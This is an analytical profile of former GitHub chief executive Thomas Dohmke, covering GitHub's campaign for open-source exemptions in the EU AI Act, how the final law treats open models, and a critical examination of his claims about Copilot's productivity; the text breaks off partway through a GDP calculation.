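# Thomas Dohmke on open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and AI coding agents

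## Who Thomas Dohmke is and what he ran

Thomas Dohmke is a German software developer and executive. From November 2021 until 2025 he was chief executive of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and work on it together. During those years GitHub's AI programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, grew to more than 20 million users. He now runs Entire, a code-hosting startup designed for AI coding agents as much as for people.

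In 2023 Dohmke publicly asked the European Union to exempt open-source developers from its AI Act. As head of GitHub, he told audiences that Copilot makes programmers much faster. He also says he expects a world with a billion developers and billions of AI agents, in which machines write most of the code. Each time, he was running a company that stood to gain if people agreed with him, so his career and his employers' business matter when judging what he said.

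### From East Berlin to GitHub

Dohmke grew up in a small apartment in Marzahn, on the eastern side of the Berlin Wall, he said in a February 2023 speech in Brussels, which GitHub published as *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI*. He gave more detail in a mid-2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. He first saw a computer at about eleven. He could not buy one, but his school kept one in the geography lab, where he and a friend learned to program because even loading a program took some knowledge of Basic. After the Wall fell, he bought a Commodore 64 and later a PC. While still young, he started a small company that wrote software for insurance agents, some of whom still worked on paper. He later moved to southern Germany to work for Mercedes. He also holds a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Glasgow.

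In 2011 Dohmke co-founded HockeyApp, a service for mobile app developers that reported what had gone wrong when an app crashed on someone's phone. On 11 December 2014, Microsoft announced that it was buying the company to add mobile support to a tool for checking whether applications are running properly (Microsoft, 2014). Through the sale, Dohmke joined Microsoft and moved to the United States with his family.

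By 2018 he was a product manager at Microsoft, working for Nat Friedman, who ran its tools for mobile developers. By Dohmke's account, Friedman had the idea of buying GitHub and worked out with a few others how to pitch it to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the board. Microsoft announced the purchase on 4 June 2018, for $7.5 billion. Dohmke then became the deal's integration manager. His job was to line up lawyers, finance, personnel and engineers from across the company, get the deal past regulators, and prepare for the first day under the new owner, in October 2018. His podcast host credited him with a pivotal role in sponsoring the acquisition, but in reply he mostly described carrying it out.

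Dohmke moved to GitHub and rose to chief product officer. In 2021 Friedman, who had become GitHub's chief executive, announced on GitHub's blog that he was leaving and that Dohmke would succeed him on 15 November. Friedman credited Dohmke with leading the work that made private repositories free for developers.

### What GitHub sells

A repository is the folder that holds a software project, along with a record of every change and who made it, which is kept by a free program called Git. GitHub, which launched in 2008, hosts repositories online and adds tools for working on them together. The most important tool is the pull request, a proposed change to a project. A programmer edits a copy of the code and submits the difference, which other people read, comment on and test. Someone with authority over the project then merges the change or rejects it. Dohmke pointed out in the podcast that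 reviewers need to know very little about the contributor, and often have only a username and the code.

That way of working comes from open source, which is software released under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Linux, the operating system on most servers, is the usual example. Dohmke likes to cite a statistic that 90 percent of the software underneath a typical application, even a closed one, comes from the open-source community. He did not give a source for the figure in the podcast, but applications do depend heavily on open source. People in the field call the makers of such components upstream developers, and the companies that build the components into products downstream. Many upstream developers are volunteers, while many downstream companies are very large, including Microsoft.

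Dohmke described GitHub as a two-sided product. One side is the home of open source and is free to use, so a great many programmers already have an account. On the other side, companies write their own closed software and pay for team and enterprise subscriptions, plus extras such as security scanning, computing time and Copilot. The free side makes the paid side easy to sell, because employers are buying something their staff know how to use. Friedman counted 73 million developers on the site in late 2021, and 84 percent of the hundred largest American companies as customers. By August 2025 Dohmke put the number of developers above 150 million.

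### Copilot, from completion to agents

Copilot began in June 2020, when OpenAI gave GitHub early access to its language model GPT-3. Dohmke recalls that Oege de Moor, who worked at GitHub, typed prompts into the model on a video call and it produced working syntax. Senior engineers at GitHub then wrote interview-style coding exercises for the model, and the team also tested whether it could write the contents of Python functions taken from open-source repositories. By August, after OpenAI had tuned the model for code, it solved 92 percent of the exercises and about 52 percent of the real functions. Dohmke attributes the gap to the fact that an exercise spells out what the code should do, while real code mostly doesn't. These are his recollections, four years later, of tests GitHub ran on its own product, but the gap is worth remembering when a coding tool scores well on tidy problems.

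The first version of Copilot only completed code. It suggested the next line or the next ten as a programmer typed, and the programmer could keep or ignore the suggestion. OpenAI had tuned the model on publicly available code from GitHub. Dohmke said it had no special access. Some of the people who had written code on GitHub went to court, and a group of them lost a case against Copilot at a federal appeals court in September 2026 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright law (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

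Copilot next gained chat, which let programmers ask questions and request changes in ordinary language. Code review followed, and by 2025 Copilot had two kinds of agent. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests, with little or no human input along the way. One of Copilot's agents worked in the programmer's editor while the programmer watched, and the other worked in the background on GitHub. This change matters for all of Dohmke's later claims because a completion tool speeds up a person's typing, while an agent takes over the task and leaves the person to check the result.

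Microsoft does not report GitHub's revenue separately, so outsiders depend on figures that executives choose to release. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote in its summary of the 2024 podcast that Copilot accounted for more than 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth, which is different from 40 percent of its revenue. To use invented numbers, if GitHub's revenue rose from $1.6 billion to $2 billion in a year, 40 percent of the rise would be $160 million, or 8 percent of the total. The same summary mentions an annual run rate of $2 billion in a sentence that could refer to Copilot or to GitHub as a whole. GitHub as a whole is likelier, since one of the hosts says a little later that Copilot reached $100 million a year in its first two years. Even if the $2 billion is for all of GitHub, Copilot accounted for much of GitHub's growth and was the part of the business Dohmke had most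 reason to promote.

### Open weights and the AI Act

The word "open" is harder to define for AI models. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer releases a model with open weights, people can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and adapt it, even without access to the training data or training code. Meta's Llama models have open weights, but Meta's licence restricts some uses, so many open-source advocates don't consider them open source.

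The EU AI Act is a 2024 European Union law that bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and adds separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name. When Dohmke spoke in Brussels, the Act was still a draft, and legislators had not yet decided how far it would apply to people who publish code or models for free.

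### The departure in August 2025

On 11 August 2025 Dohmke told GitHub's staff that he was stepping down, and GitHub published his message on its blog the same day. He wrote that his "startup roots" had "begun tugging on" him and that he wanted to be a founder again. He said he would stay through the end of the year to help with the transition. He wrote that GitHub "has never been stronger", citing its developers, its billion repositories and copies of repositories, and Copilot's 20 million users.

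Microsoft chose not to replace him directly. Axios, which had seen the internal memos, reported in *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025) that the company divided his job among existing executives. Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, took over GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, would report to Asha Sharma, a vice president for Microsoft's AI platform. Dohmke wrote in his message that GitHub would be part of CoreAI, a division Microsoft had created earlier that year under Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive, to build its AI platform and developer tools.

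The change was less abrupt than it can sound. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025) pointed out that before the announcement, Dohmke already reported to Liuson, who reported to Parikh, and CoreAI already developed technology for Copilot. But GitHub lost the one person whose whole job was GitHub and who could speak for it inside Microsoft. It is unclear whether Microsoft's decision to drop his post had anything to do with his leaving. Dohmke gave no reason except wanting to found a company, Axios reported no other, and neither account shows whether Microsoft dropped the post before or after he decided to leave.

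The symbolism was still bad for people who had worried since 2018 about what Microsoft would do with GitHub. Microsoft's executives had promised at the time of the purchase that GitHub would stay independent, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the promise lasted seven years. It also quoted Gergely Orosz, who writes a widely read newsletter for software engineers and complained in January 2026 that Microsoft was "playing reorg games" just when GitHub needed to reinvent itself. Orosz was among the investors when Entire (2026) announced its first funding less than four weeks later, so he was no longer a neutral observer.

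The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) took a more favorable view that November. It judged that closer ties carried risks but also brought money, operational skill and access to nearly every large corporate customer. It also said GitHub was again releasing new features quickly after a period of refinement.

### GitHub inside Microsoft in late 2026

A year later, Microsoft's managers were in charge of GitHub. When GitHub held its annual conference in October 2026, Parikh set out the plans on GitHub's own blog in *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026). Liuson had by then retired from full-time work. Microsoft had not publicly named a replacement when GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported her retirement. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, had also taken on developer marketing for all of Microsoft. He told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that GitHub was about 60 percent of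 the way through moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

GitHub was growing, but its servers could not always handle the load. Developers pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in 2026, more than in the two previous years together, and Constantin reported that agents now started 40 percent of pull requests. In June Microsoft was reportedly turning to Amazon, its main rival in cloud computing, for extra capacity (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*). On 17 August GitHub and Copilot went down for more than three hours. Bishop (2026, *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*) blamed AI coding tools for pushing demand beyond what GitHub had planned for. GitHub itself reported eight incidents that degraded service in October (Oleksy, 2026, *GitHub availability report*).

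GitHub's other problem was competition. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in May 2026 that GitHub's usage and revenue were up, but that newer AI coding products had overtaken its own and Parikh had privately warned colleagues of a critical threat to the unit. Dohmke's "never been stronger" was still accurate for August 2025 by the measures he used, since GitHub had more users and repositories than ever. But those numbers measure size, and a platform can keep growing while customers move their AI spending elsewhere.

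### What he and his employers stood to gain

GitHub and Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in what Dohmke argued for in his Brussels speech. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source AI code, as he said, and a law that frightened developers away from publishing would have been bad for it. Microsoft also builds products from open-source components that it gets for free. But one part of his position went against Microsoft's interests, because he wanted the burden of compliance to fall on companies that ship products, and Microsoft ships many.

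GitHub's interest in Copilot was simpler, since it sold the product and the product drove the company's growth. A claim that Copilot saves programmers time was also a reason to buy it.

Since early 2026, Dohmke's business interest has been in Entire, whose tools help teams keep track of what their coding agents do. In October, Entire launched a direct alternative to GitHub (Kelly, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*). Entire benefits if companies come to believe that agents will write most software and that existing platforms cannot handle them. Microsoft has a small hedge because its venture fund M12 is among Entire's backers (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders*).

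Dohmke's claims and his companies' own numbers should count for less than evidence from people who have nothing to sell or who have a reason to deny what he says, though none of this shows that he is wrong. For example, when Entire launched its distributed network, GeekWire reported his argument that central platforms will struggle under the load of agents. He profits if customers accept that argument, but GitHub, which has a reason to deny it, has published incident reports consistent with it. Those reports don't show that Entire's network solves the problem, and the claim that Entire accepts code up to 89 times faster than GitHub comes from Entire itself.

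## The campaign to exempt open-source developers from the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, put most duties on whoever sold or deployed a high-risk AI system, so people who published AI code for free had little to worry about. In 2022, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, added "general purpose AI systems" to its draft and expressly included open-source ones. Under that draft, a researcher who posted a trained model for others to adapt might have had many of the same duties as a company selling a high-risk product.

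GitHub had been lobbying on the Act since 2021, according to its 2023 blog post *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. Between October 2022 and July 2023 it made three public requests, which would have exempted very different things.

### Three requests

The campaign's first statement was GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper published on 20 October. It mainly argued that code is not an AI system. A working system needs several layers of software, from the tools that manage the computers to the user interface, and GitHub wanted the Act to regulate the finished system, not its layers. Three of the paper's five recommendations followed from this. The Act should state that code and models that cannot produce outputs by themselves are not AI systems. It should also treat the free sharing of code and models as research, which the draft already exempted, and drop the Council's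 clause on pre-trained general-purpose models.

Another recommendation protected GitHub itself. The draft placed duties on any "distributor" that made an AI system available in the EU, and GitHub asked legislators to clarify that code-hosting platforms were not distributors. It compared these platforms to logistics companies that carry parts between manufacturers.

The last recommendation built on a clause from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. In GitHub's version, the Act would not apply to an open-source AI system until someone offered it as a high-risk system or took payment for it, including payment for technical support. GitHub made the clause stricter in one respect, since the Act would apply to a high-risk system even if it was free. The company wrote that it did not want to create a "perverse incentive" to publish a system as open source just to escape the law.

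Dohmke's speech on 3 February 2023 included none of these limits. He said that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act" and that "the compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products". GitHub linked to the position paper above the published text of the speech, and its later blog post described the speech as building on the company's proposal for a tailored exemption. The speech can fairly be read as a summary of that proposal. Dohmke also told the audience that he had never spoken on public policy before.

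Still, the short version is a different rule, because it exempts people for who they are, whatever their system does. It also leaves the hardest case unresolved: a company that publishes a large model for free is an open-source developer and arguably also an entity shipping a product. Dohmke's own example of European success, the image generator Stable Diffusion, was such a case. He said that training it had cost more than €500,000 and that two companies were among its backers, whereas the developers he described a few minutes later were volunteers with two jobs.

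Parliament adopted its own draft in June 2023, before the third request. The draft exempted open-source components but not foundation models, its term for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. GitHub's chief legal officer, McKinley (2023), welcomed the exemption but worried about the exclusion of foundation models, writing in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* that it was unclear how volunteers and academics could comply with duties designed for products.

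GitHub then joined five organisations that publish or support open AI and open culture: Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. Their joint paper, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, accepted baseline duties for every foundation model on the market. These were transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The coalition wanted to limit the heavier duties to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass some threshold, and it had specific complaints:

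- A quality management system, which the coalition called the biggest obstacle, presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law.
- Independent auditors are expensive, and outside experts can already examine an open model.
- Nobody in a loose group of volunteers can promise to keep records for ten years.
- Only the owner of the computers can measure how much energy training used, and volunteers usually borrow the computers.

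The coalition's position had a gap because it also wanted the law to say that posting a component in a public repository does not put it on the market. If a foundation model counts as a component, a model that its makers only posted in such a repository would escape even the baseline duties. The coalition complained that Parliament's draft never defined "component".

### The argument for placing the burden on products

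The coalition argues for Dohmke's position better in its paper than he does in his speech, because the paper gives examples. EleutherAI has released more than two dozen language models, and for nearly three years it was a volunteer group with no legal status. A rule that such a group cannot follow does not make its models safer, because the group will either ignore the rule or stop publishing.

The argument about responsibility applies whatever a developer's resources. A developer who publishes a training library cannot know whether a stranger will use it for a spam filter or for software that ranks job applicants, but the company selling the ranking software does. That company chooses the data, has contracts with employers and can test the product on the kind of people it will affect. Making the company legally responsible would give it a reason to pick well-documented components, which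 would give developers who want people to use their work a reason to document it.

The coalition also argued that openness lets outsiders find faults. Its best example is Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into flattering illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, whose training dataset LAION had published. A reporter could therefore find the specific images that made this output more likely, which nobody outside the company could have done with a closed model.

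But that example supports less than the coalition wanted. The reporter needed the training data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. The coalition also noted that, unlike ordinary software, a finished model cannot be understood without knowing how its makers trained it. If so, the company that sells the ranking software needs information from upstream to do its job, and somebody must be required to provide it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that the Act's drafters recognised that developers further upstream may be better placed to reduce some harms.

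The argument is therefore strong for libraries and small models, and much weaker for general-purpose models, where training largely determines what the model can do.

### What the law exempts

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its broadest open-source provision, Article 2(12), exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned, or subject to the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from the Linux Foundation's European arm, shows that the exemption covers only systems with minimal or no risk, which have no duties under the Act anyway.

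The Act's narrower provisions give open-source developers more relief. Under Article 25(4), developers of open-source tools and components do not have to provide documentation to companies that build them into high-risk systems. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from two of their four basic duties: keeping technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54(6) exempts providers of these models based outside the EU from appointing an official representative there. None of the relief for general-purpose models applies to those with systemic risk.

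According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, the exemption should also not cover components that someone sells or otherwise monetises. Posting components in an open repository does not by itself count as monetising them.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk at 100 times that compute. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* reports that, to qualify for the exemptions, a model's licence must leave users free to access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence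 fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user limit. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another law firm, Cobalt, lists recruitment software among these systems. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

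The table shows how the three requests and the law apply to five cases. The first four are free and under an open-source licence: a library for training models, a student's small spam-filter model, a general-purpose model, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The fifth is software that a company sells for ranking job applicants.

| Case | GitHub, October 2022 | Dohmke, February 2023 | Coalition, July 2023 | The law in December 2026 |
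|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training library | Outside the Act | Exempt | Outside the Act | No duties |
| Small free model | Outside until someone sells it or offers it as high-risk | Exempt | Outside unless someone sells it or puts it to a regulated use | No duties, unless someone puts it to a regulated use |
| General-purpose model | Outside until someone sells it or offers it as high-risk | Exempt | Baseline duties once on the market | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
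| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Same as above, with no separate category | Exempt on the plain wording | Baseline duties, plus heavier ones above a threshold | All duties, including safety testing and incident reports |
| Company's hiring tool | Company carries the duties | Company carries the duties | Company carries the duties | Company carries the duties, from December 2027 |

Everyone agreed about the hiring tool and largely agreed about the library, but they disagreed about general-purpose models. Publishing the weights of the most capable models does not reduce their developers' obligations under the law, which is the opposite of what Dohmke's sentence implied. The rules for ordinary open models are in some ways lighter than what GitHub's coalition had offered to accept, since they don't require technical documentation or impose a general duty to assess risks.

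This leniency puts the company with the hiring tool at a disadvantage. If it builds on an open general-purpose model, it carries the full high-risk duties, but the model's provider does not owe it the information that a closed provider would. The reasoning, according to Slaughter and May, is that open models tend to be transparent already. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but this may not be enough for the company to explain how the model was trained.

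### How much of this was Dohmke's doing

The legal affairs committee's report, which included an open-source clause, is dated 12 September 2022, five weeks before GitHub's position paper and almost five months before the speech. The Commission had exempted non-commercial open-source software from two other draft laws that year, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, so legislators had a precedent to follow.

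Jordan Maris, who works on EU policy for the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, has made a rival claim to authorship. In a forum discussion of the Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he wrote that he "was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act while working for the EU. He attached no document to support this account of his own importance, but unlike Dohmke, he was in a position to write legal text.

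The speech doesn't seem to have changed many minds on the disputed point. Four months later, Parliament voted for a text that denied the exemption to foundation models. The final law softened this by setting two levels of duty divided by a threshold, as Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others had asked. This may be a coincidence, and any credit would belong to all six organisations that made the request. GitHub's earlier lobbying may also have reached the legal affairs committee before September 2022, since the company says it had been involved from the start. On this evidence, Dohmke was a well-known advocate for an exemption that others had already drafted.

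### Open-washing

An exemption for open source gives companies a reason to call their products open source, a practice critics call open-washing. Yew and colleagues describe how a firm could comply with the letter of the Act while giving the public little of value. It might withhold documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form, or publish a model that almost nobody can afford to run. They predict this behaviour mostly by analogy with other laws and report few actual cases.

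The guidelines came out a month after their paper and closed part of the gap, because the Commission now considers a model with a restrictive licence ineligible. But the guidelines did not settle what "open" should mean for training data. Maris wrote that "a certain big tech company" had been telling lawmakers that open weights and open source were the same thing, and that lawmakers liked this idea because it removed their questions about data. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to release the data or describe it in detail. A critic in the same discussion replied that this still left "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance".

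On this point the Act is closer to the big company's position than to Maris's. A model with a permissive licence and published weights can qualify without its training data or training code, as long as the provider publishes a summary of the data. Dohmke's speech did not address this. GitHub anticipated the general problem in its position paper and proposed that the Act cover anything high-risk or paid for. That would stop a company from selling a high-risk product under an open-source label, but not from giving away a model to weaken its competitors.

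### Misuse of open weights

The principle that responsibility belongs with whoever ships the product doesn't cover a criminal who downloads a model and uses it to write malware, because the criminal ships no product and will not file compliance documents. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains why the developer can't do much either. Request limits, monitoring and watermarks depend on the developer running the model, and a user with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. He cites a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks in which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly. The result shows knowledge more than ability, but R1 dates from January 2025 and is well behind today's models.

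The Act partly handles the worst cases, because models with systemic risk get no exemption. Their providers must test them and reduce the risks, and for an open-weight model that work has to happen before release. But the threshold for systemic risk is based on training compute, and De Gregorio warns that such a threshold can miss an efficient model that is still dangerous. The EU can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, but somebody has to notice the danger first, and by then people may have copied the weights.

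The 2026 amendment went further for one kind of misuse by banning AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to systems intended for this and to those that foreseeably do it and lack reasonable safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, and open-source release is one example in the text. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The open-source exemption has never covered banned practices, so anyone who places an open-source image generator on the EU market now has to think about safeguards. Dohmke celebrated image generators in Brussels, and the EU has made their developers responsible for this harm, along with the people who misuse them.

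In the speech, Dohmke talked about AI that would help disabled people, address climate change and save lives. He did not discuss misuse or mention catastrophic risk. When McKinley wrote about harm that summer, her examples were biased decisions and misinformation. The speech therefore gives little indication of what Dohmke would want done about an open-weight model that could help someone carry out a serious attack.

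### Copilot and the people who wrote the code

A group of open-source programmers was suing GitHub while Dohmke was defending open-source authors in Brussels. They had filed a proposed class action in November 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their public code to train Copilot. Open-source licences commonly require that the author's name and copyright notice stay with the code. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the notice.

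The programmers have lost most of the case. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that the judge dismissed several claims in May 2023, three months after the speech. In an order made public in July 2024, he also dismissed the claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright notices from a work. He found that the programmers had not shown that Copilot was likely to produce identical code. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024) reports that he let the claim for breach of open-source licences go ahead.

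The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026, but for a different reason (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, 2026). The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, but held that Copilot does not remove a notice from an existing copy, because it creates new work that never had one. They refused to consider a second theory, about the input side of the process, because the programmers had forfeited it. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract. The courts have therefore not yet decided the question most authors would care about, whether training Copilot on open-source code broke the licences.

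Some supporters of open source did not want the programmers suing GitHub to win. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a big win for programmers and internet users because it stopped a narrow rule from becoming a broad new source of liability. It is also consistent to want less regulation for open-source developers and to believe that the law allows training on their code. Those developers would have gained from the exemption either way. But GitHub's claim that it "has represented the open source community" in the EU should be discounted somewhat, because part of that community was suing it. The Act kept two duties for open general-purpose models, the copyright policy and the data summary, which protect people whose work goes into training. Dohmke's exemption,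 as he worded it, would have removed both.

### What developers have done so far

Early evidence of how developers have responded to the Act comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a model, dataset or demo, for references to the Act. They found 1,394 relevant references, a rate of 0.033 percent. About four in five were statements about compliance, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. These tended to cover who was responsible more than how anyone had complied.

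The low count does not prove that people are breaking the law, because many of these projects have no duties under the Act, companies may deal with compliance elsewhere, and the researchers collected their data only weeks after the Commission gained the power to issue fines. The researchers suspect that some publishers are relying on the open-source exemption without qualifying for it. A model uploaded to Hugging Face qualifies only if it has a suitable licence and published information about its design and use. A third of the models had no model card, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8 percent declared a licence in a form that software could read.

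Some developers have also misunderstood the rules. One owner argued that the Act did not apply because the model was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also suggest that platforms might face legal risk when their users don't comply. GitHub had sought protection from that kind of risk in 2022 by asking not to count as a distributor.

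The study does contain one example of the loss Dohmke had warned about. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, later versions of the model he had praised in Brussels, told users that they had retired both, partly to tidy up their range of models and partly in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements. It is therefore hard to know how much the Act mattered.

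## Claims about Copilot's productivity gains and the share of AI-written code

In the Brussels speech in which he asked for the exemption, Dohmke also said that Copilot let developers "write their code in half the time". He made many claims of this kind while he ran GitHub, usually with a number attached:

- **June 2022.** In his first keynote as chief executive, he said Copilot was writing 40 percent of the code and would write 80 percent in five years "in those files where it's enabled". The wording is his own recollection, from the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast.
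- **October 2022.** He gave CNBC the same two figures, in an interview that also ran as NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*. The article added that Copilot cut total project time by up to 55 percent.
- **February 2023.** "Half the time" comes from the speech that GitHub published on 3 February. Eleven days later, Dohmke wrote in a post for GitHub (2023) that developers were building 46 percent of their code with Copilot, or 61 percent in Java, and coding up to 55 percent faster.
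- **June 2023.** With two co-authors, he estimated that AI coding tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030.
- **Later in 2023.** He said that Copilot would write 80 percent of code "sooner than later", in Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code “sooner than later”*.
- **2024.** He put Copilot's share at "about half" in a conference interview published by AI Engineer.

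Dohmke's figures for June 2022 conflict. He remembers saying 40 percent, but his February 2023 post gives 27 percent. The higher figure may have covered only languages that Copilot handled well, since GitHub's earliest figure was for Python, but he didn't mention this condition to CNBC. The share reached 46 percent eight months later, so the rise was either 19 percentage points or only 6.

### Four different quantities

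Acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that a developer keeps. Share of code is the proportion of a file's text that came from Copilot. Time per task is how long a piece of work takes, and economic value is what the finished work is worth. Each can change without the others changing by the same amount.

Suppose Copilot makes 100 suggestions of three lines each. The developer keeps 30 of them and types another 106 lines by hand. The acceptance rate is 30 percent, but Copilot has written 90 of the 196 lines, or 46 percent.

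Suppose the same developer works eight hours a day and spends three of them writing code. Dohmke told Freethink that developers code for only two to four hours a day. Copilot writes 46 percent of the lines, but these are mostly easy and would have taken the developer 54 minutes to type. Reading and correcting them takes 20 minutes, so the developer saves 34 minutes, which is 19 percent of the coding time and 7 percent of the day. If reading and correcting them took an hour, the developer would lose six minutes, even though Copilot would still have written 46 percent of the code.

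Dohmke and his allies often skipped these steps. NBC Connecticut reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, said developers had accepted 35 percent of Copilot's suggestions and called this a 35 percent increase in productivity. In the same article, Dohmke suggested comparing 40 percent of a company's spending on developers with Copilot's price of $10 a month. He didn't need to exaggerate, because even 7 percent of a programmer's salary is far more than $10 a month.

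### The experiment behind "half the time"

The speed claim rests on one experiment, which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran in May and June 2022 and reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They recruited 95 freelance programmers through a job site and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a text request and returned the correct text response, without handling real network traffic. The programmers could see the twelve tests their code had to pass. Pay depended on speed and ranged from $20 to $160.

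Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. "Half the time" is a fair summary, but "55 percent faster" understates the result, since finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working at more than twice the speed. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few people. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of reductions reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 21 to 89 percent.

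Dohmke also told Freethink that 78 percent of the Copilot group had succeeded, compared with 70 percent of the group without it. The percentages are right, but Peng and colleagues found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to other programming work. The task was short and fully specified, a common exercise that the model had probably seen many times in training. Participants did not have to understand an old codebase or persuade a colleague to approve a change, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the code. They acknowledged most of these limits, although three of the four worked for Microsoft or GitHub. In his speech, Dohmke applied the result to developers in general, and CNBC's article applied it to whole projects.

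### From accepted suggestions to $1.5 trillion

The GDP estimate comes from *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023). Marco Iansiti was at Harvard Business School and Keystone.AI, a consulting firm where Greg Richards also worked. Dohmke ran GitHub, which sold Copilot and supplied the data, and staff at GitHub and Microsoft helped with the analysis.

The data covered 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30 percent of suggestions on average. The rate rose the longer people used the tool and was still rising after six months. The departure of unhappy users doesn't fully explain this, since the same individuals also accepted more suggestions over time. But better models or a growing habit of pressing the tab key could also have raised the rate.

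Dohmke and his colleagues sorted developers into five groups by how active they had been on GitHub before they got Copilot. The least active group accepted 31.9 percent of suggestions and the most active 26.2 percent. They concluded that less experienced developers benefit more. That is plausible, and later experiments support it, but activity on GitHub is a crude measure of experience. A developer with twenty years' experience on another platform would count as a beginner. Beginners may also accept more suggestions because they are worse at spotting bad ones.

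None of this measures productivity. The study had no comparison group without Copilot and did not time any work. It used acceptance as a stand-in for productivity because an earlier survey had found that developers who accepted more suggestions also felt more productive.

The calculation of the gain to GDP has three inputs:

1. Developers become 30 percent more productive.
2. The world has 45 million developers in 2030, so the gain is equivalent to 15 million additional ones.
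3. Each additional developer adds nearly $100,000 to GDP. This figure comes from a report by the recruitment firm Korn Ferry, which forecast that a shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers would cost $8.4 trillion.

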